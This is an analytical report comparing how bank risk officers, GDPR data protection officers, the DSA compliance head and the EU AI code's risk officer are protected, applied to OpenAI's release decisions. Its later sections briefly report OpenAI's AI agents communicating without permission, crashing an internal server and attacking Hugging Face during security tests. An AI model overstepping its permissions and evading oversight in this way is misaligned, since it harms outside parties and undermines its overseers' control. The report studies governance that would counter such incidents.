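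This is the strongest evidence against relying on an appointment alone, but it has limits. The law required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could tell from public documents only whether a bank had an officer, not whether the officer reported to both. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for them to use the size comparison on risk officers. Risk also fell generally after the law passed, so the law's other reforms may have hidden a small effect.

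Balasubramanyan and colleagues regard their result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because their study measures whether a bank has a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's measures how strong the risk function is. That is plausible, since a bank that had never wanted a risk officer had little reason to give one any power. But lawmakers write such rules mainly for reluctant companies, because careful ones appoint a risk officer anyway.

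Some risk officers may even have increased risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that they encouraged banks to use new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. One reason was that risk officers' professional goal was the highest return for a given level of risk, and derivatives helped a bank move right up to its limits. Kim Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers thought the safety margin below those limits did not serve shareholders. She also suggested that other managers became less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

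Another possible explanation is that banks hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management, perhaps because they needed it. Even so, rules that specify an officer's independence but not the officer's aim leave a gap, because a risk officer with full access to the board can use it to recommend more risk.

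### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had plenty of people whose job was to prevent losses like the one it suffered when the investment firm Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Archegos, which managed the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, had borrowed from several banks to bet heavily on a small number of shares. When the share prices fell, it could not provide the extra cash its lenders demanded. Credit Suisse put its loss at about $5.5 billion (Credit Suisse, 2021).

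Credit Suisse's board commissioned an investigation from the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people and concluded that the bank did have a system of risk controls. At least half a dozen units were responsible for monitoring this kind of exposure, some in the business that served Archegos and others in the separate risk department, according to Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021).

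The controls also produced warnings. Archegos repeatedly went over the bank's limits by large amounts, and some employees raised concerns, but it was able to keep trading for months. The report, as quoted in The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* (2021), found that both the business and the risk function "failed to heed these signs".

The risk staff lacked standing. The central lesson of Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* is that the business feared losing the client more than it feared the client's risks, and that the risk department was not tough enough to resist. Two executives jointly ran the business, and each believed the other was responsible for the part that dealt with Archegos. Senior management did not know the size of the exposure until Archegos collapsed, as Hetzner (2021) reported.

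A direct reporting line to the board would have helped only if risk staff had used it, and staff who have spent years giving way to the business may stop thinking of a breached limit as something to report. The power to block further trades once a client exceeded its limit would probably have helped more, because the business would then have had to ask for an exception.

### Eight months without a risk officer

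Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped doing the job in April 2022, and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). Interest rates rose steeply in those eight months.

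The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure described a decision that a risk officer ought to have challenged. In April 2022 the bank changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. This lowered its measured interest-rate risk but did not make its holdings any safer. The reviewers considered the change poorly supported.

The vacancy alone does not explain the failure, because the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk at various times since 2017, when it did have a risk officer. Long vacancies had also occurred elsewhere. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at a Citigroup lending unit, said his post had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. That example offers little reassurance, since American mortgage lending was in crisis that year, and Rossi himself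 thought such a gap made it hard to manage risk properly across a bank.

The vacancy does show that rules protecting an officer from removal do not help when the post is empty. A deadline for appointing a successor, or a named deputy with the same access to the board, would address this weakness.

Outside supervision was slow too. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* recounts that supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal order on the bank's board oversight and risk management, and that the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve has since begun a broader inquiry, announced in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, because staff carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope.

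### How EU law protects data protection officers

A data protection officer advises an organisation on its use of personal data and monitors whether it obeys the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one since May 2018 at public authorities and at companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. Article 38 sets out the officer's position:

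- The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must provide the necessary resources and access to the data and to the operations that use it.
- Nobody may give the officer instructions on how to carry out the job.
- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
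- The officer may have other duties, as long as they do not create a conflict of interest.

The GDPR's ban on penalising data protection officers for doing their job covers a lost bonus or a blocked promotion, whereas the DSA protects the head of compliance only against removal. Organisations that break the GDPR's rules on data protection officers risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

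The data protection officer has no veto. When a company plans something risky, such as using face recognition on its customers, it must seek the officer's advice on the risk assessment, but it can reject that advice. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

Employers rarely admit to dismissing an officer for being difficult. At Leistritz, a German engineering company, the data protection officer also led the legal team. The company dismissed her in 2018, less than six months after she took on the data protection role, and said it was outsourcing both jobs. Under German law, an employer can dismiss a data protection officer it is required to appoint only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal is unrelated to data protection, and a reorganisation did not qualify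 as one.

Leistritz argued that this went further than EU law permits, but the EU's Court of Justice disagreed in June 2022. The GDPR itself bans only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, but member states may add stricter protection if it does not undermine the regulation's aims. For example, a national rule would go too far if it kept an incompetent officer in the post.

The German rule protects an officer far better than the EU minimum. Under the minimum, an officer has to link the dismissal to advice the company disliked, and the company can easily attribute it to a reorganisation instead. Most member states have no rule as strict as Germany's, so officers doing the same job for one company's subsidiaries in two member states can have very different protection.

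In February 2023 the court ruled on conflicts of interest in a case involving X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer that had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must assess case by case whether there is a conflict. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that chairing a works council is normally incompatible with the role, because the council decides which employee data to request and how to use it.

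The test depends on what a person decides, not on seniority or job title, so it can rule out even other control staff. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit. Those departments used personal data, so the officer was monitoring decisions he had made as their head. The same reasoning underlies the AI code's condition that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research.

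### What officers told their regulators

In 2023, 25 national regulators asked organisations and their data protection officers how the officer's role worked in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these regulators together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The regulators received 17,490 responses, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

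Most of the data protection officers said they had the necessary skills, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But the regulators also found officers with too few resources, officers whose other jobs conflicted with the role, and officers who did not report to the highest level of management. Some organisations had not appointed an officer, although the law required it.

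These are failures to provide what Article 38 expressly requires, more than five years after it took effect. An officer who also works full-time in the legal department may be formally independent but have no time to examine a new product.

The survey is weaker evidence of officers' influence than its size suggests. About 86% of the responses came from organisations answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to describe the arrangement favourably. Officers may also feel independent because their organisations ignore their advice and so have no reason to interfere with it. It would have been more useful to ask how often the organisation had changed or abandoned a plan on the officer's advice.

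### Structure without influence

Sociologists use the term "symbolic compliance" for an office that satisfies a law without affecting what the company does. The American scholar Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

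The same could happen under the DSA, since X's second auditor accepted interviews and internal documents as proof of "sufficient" authority.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers, merely to satisfy bank supervisors". Their results count against this as a general description of banks, but the Dodd-Frank results fit it well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters, who studied financial institutions that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and found the effect largely symbolic.

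Compliance staff do not always accept a role without real influence. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) describes research on other areas of law which found that they exaggerate the danger of punishment to expand their own jobs. Mikes's study of risk departments found that their experts sometimes worked to extend their authority and sometimes to limit it. An officer who defines the job as measuring risk can avoid responsibility for the decisions that follow.

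There is also good evidence that organisational structure can change outcomes. A 2006 study of diversity programmes by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly covered 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training managers about bias had little effect on who became a manager. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress had the largest effect, and it made the other programmes work better. Any such office therefore risks symbolic compliance, but companies can avoid it.

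### What may not carry over to AI developers

Bank risk officers mostly protect the bank. The studies measure share prices, profits and bad loans, which directors already care about, so directors have a reason to act on a warning. An AI developer's risk officer may have to warn that a very profitable model will harm people outside the company. Reporting to the board could be less effective in that case, unless fines or the directors' own duties give them a reason to act. Data protection officers are a closer comparison because they too protect people outside the company.

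Banks also measure much of their risk in money. At Credit Suisse, anyone who checked could see that Archegos had exceeded its limits. The results of tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon are much easier to dispute, so an AI risk officer needs more technical standing than a bank's risk officer.

Supervision also differs between banks and AI developers. Examiners monitor large American banks all year, and capital rules limit the damage if risk management fails. Even with these safeguards, the Dodd-Frank appointments had no measurable effect. The AI Office has supervised developers for a much shorter time, and no capital requirement can absorb the harm from a dangerous model.

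A bank makes thousands of trades and loans a day, far more than any risk officer can review, but an AI developer releases a few major models a year, so its officer can examine each one in detail. A board or regulator can later check what the officer advised and what the company did. There will probably never be enough developers for a statistical study like those of banks, so records of individual releases may be the best evidence available.

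## Which design would give an AI firm's risk officer the most authority?

The code of practice would probably give a risk officer the most authority, because it puts the officer closest to the release decision. The officer runs the risk assessments, and the company may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. But the code is voluntary, and a company could sideline its risk officer more easily under it than under Article 41 of the DSA, which makes the officer hardest to remove. The due diligence directive provides for no such officer.

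OpenAI, for example, will soon have to work with both. It has signed the code for its models, and in August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules.

| Lever | DSA, Article 41 | AI code of practice | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from product work | The compliance function is independent of "operational functions" | At larger companies, the executive who monitors risk may not run research or product development | No rule |
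| Reporting line | Directly to the management body | None for the risk officer; assurance goes to the supervisory function or another independent body | No rule |
| Access to information | No express right | The officer conducts risk assessments; resources include information | No rule |
| Appointment and removal | The management body must approve removal; no rule on appointment | No rule | No rule |
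| Resources | "Sufficient" to monitor compliance | Staff, money, information and computing power, "appropriate" to the risk | No rule for an officer |
| Power to delay or stop | None for the officer; the company must assess critical features before launch | None for the officer; the company may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable | None for the officer; the company may have to change its plans or suspend a supplier |
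| Protection from retaliation | Against removal only | An example of good risk culture; EU whistleblower law also applies | Anonymous or confidential reporting |
| Channel to the regulator | Cooperating with the Commission is part of the job | The AI Office's whistleblower tool | Anyone with objective grounds can report a breach |

### Removal and rank

Article 41 requires only that the head of compliance be a senior manager, whereas the code's risk officer belongs to the management body in its executive function. An executive is usually present when colleagues choose a release date and can object before it is announced, but a senior manager one level down may hear the date afterwards. Rank therefore helps the officer more often than protection against removal, which matters only in a serious conflict.

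That protection also does not stop officers from leaving voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures from safety and ethics posts that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Article 41 would not have prevented these departures, and it has no rule on who chooses a successor. The departures do not show that OpenAI pushed anyone out.

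OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement. An interim officer is in a weak position to contradict the executives who will decide whether to make the appointment permanent.

### Separation, resources and assurance

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, and Jain began reporting to her (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). Glaese would probably fail the code's condition that the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research. Jain is more likely to meet it, but her manager helps run the work she monitors. Unless OpenAI gives the monitoring role to another executive, it may have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement is clear enough without relying on the presumption.

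ChatGPT's head of compliance could not take Jain's place in that structure, because Article 41 requires a direct line to the management body.

The code's provision on resources is more useful to an AI company's officer because it expressly includes computing power. PYMNTS reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened. A fixed safety budget would then have to cover more releases each year, so an officer could argue that "appropriate" resources must grow with the number of models.

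The DSA's yearly independent audit is stricter than the code's rule on outside assurance, but it will usually come too late to affect a particular release. An internal auditor can act sooner, and Schuett suggests that internal audit could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. That would help a tester whose own risk officer had given in to the product side.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

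None of the three designs gives a risk officer the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, a committee of directors called the Safety and Security Committee has that power, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, explains. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

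The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models too. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a loss for the public, which makes its acknowledgement that the committee has delayed releases somewhat more credible. The reasons for the delays are not public, and it is not known whether a safety leader had asked for them.

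The attorneys general of California and Delaware also required, as one condition of OpenAI's restructuring, that the company's directors consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This duty is stronger than any that the three EU instruments place on directors. However, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so an executive could argue that a release date is a commercial matter.

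The committee's weakness is its access to information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In the weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

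A risk officer at OpenAI would know things the committee doesn't but would lack its power. A guaranteed reporting line to the committee would probably give the officer more authority than a grander title would.

### ChatGPT under the DSA

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Some press reports gave an earlier date. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, mentions both four months and the end of November, which is only three months after the designation.

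ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU when the Commission acted, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

OpenAI had not announced a head of compliance for ChatGPT by early December. It does not have to, because Article 41 requires it to give the name only to the Commission and the national regulator.

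### Could one person hold both posts?

Neither the DSA nor the code forbids one person from being both ChatGPT's head of compliance and the executive who monitors the risk of OpenAI's models. The two jobs also overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the systemic risks of its models, and the DSA requires search engines to assess risks to elections. One officer could use the same test results under both laws.

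OpenAI already combines work on the two laws at a less senior level. It has advertised for a San Francisco lawyer to lead compliance work on both, along with Britain's Online Safety Act (OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*). The lawyer would join the team that advises on AI products, and so could support the compliance function but would be an awkward choice to head it.

The main legal difficulty is independence. The code's officer is an executive and may take part in the decision to release a model. If that model then goes into ChatGPT, a combined officer would also have to monitor whether the launch complies with the DSA. EU courts and regulators have treated this kind of self-review as a conflict of interest for data protection officers. The combined role would be safer if the officer could object to a release but had no part in approving it.

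Combining the posts would also leave a gap in the officer's protection. Article 41 covers only removal as head of compliance, so OpenAI could take away the officer's responsibility for models without asking the management body, provided it left the DSA title in place. For a company of OpenAI's size, two officers who share evidence and can both reach the same directors would be more robust, and a warning from both would be harder to dismiss as one person's excessive caution.

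### Which board would hear the warning?

OpenAI Ireland Limited publishes ChatGPT's user figures and issued OpenAI's annual DSA report, *Transparency Report 2025*. If it is the only provider of ChatGPT, the service's head of compliance has to report only to that company's directors.

Under the Commission's reasoning in the X case, the head of compliance should also be able to reach the American company's board. Treating the nonprofit as part of the provider would be harder because it owns only part of OpenAI. The Commission could not presume control from full ownership and would have to rely on the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the directors.

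The code doesn't specify whom the risk officer reports to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could be the "suitable independent body" that receives assurance, but it isn't very independent of the company. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second such member.

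The simplest solution is for both officers to report to the committee as well as to whichever board the law requires. The Irish directors would still receive every warning about ChatGPT, and so would the committee, which can delay the model behind it.

### Does the officer's remit include the chat function?

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. If a teenager spent an evening discussing self-harm with the chatbot in such a conversation, it is unclear whether ChatGPT's head of compliance would be responsible for that risk.

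In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) discuss whether the designation covers ChatGPT's chat function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the different functions. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, which suggests that ChatGPT's chat function may be outside the designation. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function on that basis.

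That case is fairly strong, since OpenAI has built search into the same product. A head of compliance who could examine only the answers for which ChatGPT had searched the web would miss much of how people use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even on the narrow reading, the assessment can cover the underlying model, because training affects how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources.

The officer's remit also covers advertising, which OpenAI is introducing to ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider it far-fetched that the Commission might designate OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, in which case OpenAI would need a compliance function for that law too.

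The DSA officer's remit would not cover a model that OpenAI sells only to other businesses, so the risk officer would have to rely on the code.

### A dispute over four weeks

Suppose an AI company plans to add a new model to its search chatbot next Monday, three weeks before a national election in an EU country. The risk officer has found that the model can run thousands of persuasive political conversations under false identities, and that its safeguards often fail to stop this. The officer asks for a four-week delay to improve the safeguards and repeat the tests. The head of product refuses because a competitor is about to launch.

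**Under Article 41**, the officer will probably get at least a short delay if the new model is likely to have a critical impact and nobody has assessed its effect on elections, because a launch on Monday would then break the law. If the company has already assessed that effect, the head of product can reply that it has done what Article 34 requires.

The officer can then warn the management body, but Article 41 gives the officer no right to call a meeting and does not suspend the launch while the directors consider the warning. A board that next meets in a month would hear about the problem after the election. If the directors meet in time, they must take an active part in the decision, but they are free to side with the head of product. The model would probably still launch on Monday, even though the officer is hard to remove and can contact the Commission.

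Under the code, the officer has better evidence from the start because they ran the tests. The officer can argue that the company cannot yet honestly call the risk acceptable, given the safety margin the code requires. The head of product might answer that monitoring after release is the better way to deal with manipulation. OpenAI takes a similar view of many such risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

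The outcome depends on who decides under the company's Framework. If the chief executive decides, the officer may be overruled and has no guaranteed route to the supervisory function. The officer could still propose offering the model only to vetted users until after the election, since the European Commission's chapter gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. If the launch goes ahead in full, the Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. The officer could ask the company to list the discovery of an organised influence campaign as one of these conditions, so that such a discovery would oblige it to update the report.

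Under the due diligence directive, the risk officer has almost no legal grounds to act on, because the directive doesn't cover customers' use of the product. Even if the officer wanted the four-week delay because contractors were working dangerous hours to label training data, the company could hire more contractors instead, and no particular person would have to listen to the officer.

A duty on the whole company still has an advantage, because the head of product cannot treat harm as the compliance department's problem when no such department is required. In banking, some researchers suspect that managers became less careful once a risk officer was in charge of risk, and compulsory appointments had no measurable effect. A careful company may do well with a general duty and the freedom to organise itself. But when a risk officer faces a determined head of product, that freedom favours the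 head of product.

**Under a combination**, the dispute could run as follows:

1. The officer has the raw test results by right and puts the objection in writing on the day the head of product refuses.
2. The objection automatically puts the launch on hold and goes to a committee of non-executive directors, which must decide within, say, ten days.
3. The committee hears both sides and asks an internal auditor or outside assessor whether the tests support the officer's conclusion.
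4. The directors approve the launch, delay it or restrict it, and record their reasons.
5. The company includes the objection and the decision in its Model Report. Meanwhile, the chief executive cannot dismiss the officer or cut their pay without the committee's consent.

The officer may still lose if the directors decide that two weeks are enough, or that vetted users can have the model on Monday. But the head of product now has to persuade them before the launch, whereas under Article 41 the officer has to reach them in time to stop it. At OpenAI, the directors' duty to consider only the mission would also weaken the argument about the competitor.

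### Does independence cost influence?

Chen argued for merging OpenAI's safety and research teams to give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that critics think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

Chen's point is well supported. X's compliance function was formally independent, but the business side was slow to answer it, and such delays do more harm when release cycles are shorter.

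A company can place safety testers in the research team, where daily contact with researchers keeps them informed, and still have a risk officer outside the team decide their pay and promotion. The testers then don't depend on the head of research for their next job. The company can also give the officer a right to see raw results and a seat in launch meetings.

The officer would still lose some influence. Researchers may speak less freely to a tester who reports to someone else, and colleagues can settle matters in conversations without the officer. No rule can prevent this. The loss seems worth accepting when a decision could cause large-scale harm, because that is when the officer most needs to be free to disagree.

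The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the argument. OpenAI's agents had been communicating without permission since May, two months before the merger, so the problem began under the old structure despite its greater separation.

### Control over removal

The easiest improvement to Article 41 would be to borrow the bank rule that the management body "in its supervisory function" must approve a removal. The Commission could add the same rule to the code when it next revises it. Companies could already adopt the rule themselves, since neither text forbids it.

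The rule would need adjusting at a company like OpenAI, where the same people hold most of the seats on two boards. Executives would have to abstain, and perhaps directors with commercial ties to the company should too. *Not For Private Gain* notes that two recently appointed directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The rule should also cover appointment, pay and any major reduction in the officer's duties. Otherwise a chief executive could choose a deferential officer at the start or gradually remove the officer's duties. The rule may lead directors to keep a poor officer to avoid appearing to retaliate, but that risk seems tolerable if they can dismiss the officer for bad work and have to record why.

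### A power to delay

A permanent veto would give the officer the most authority, but an officer who can block any release effectively shares ownership of the risk and can no longer monitor the decision from outside. Executives would also have a strong reason to appoint someone who would never use the veto.

A temporary hold would avoid most of these problems. The officer could stop a launch only until the supervisory committee decided whether it should go ahead. A mistaken hold would delay the launch by days. Kolter's testimony suggests that an AI developer can tolerate such delays, although directors imposed the ones at OpenAI, and executives might be more resistant to holds imposed by an employee.

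The hold would need limits. It should not apply to urgent security fixes, because delaying them could be more dangerous than releasing them. The officer should have to give written reasons for each hold, and the committee should review how often the officer uses the power and ask for an explanation if it is never used. An officer who held every release would soon lose the directors' confidence.

The risk officer's power to order a hold should also cover training and testing. On 4 July 2026 OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed its security tests after a repair. A hold during those three days would have done far less harm than the attack that followed. But someone would first have had to recognise the danger, and the staff who investigated the earlier activity had not thought it serious enough to stop the test.
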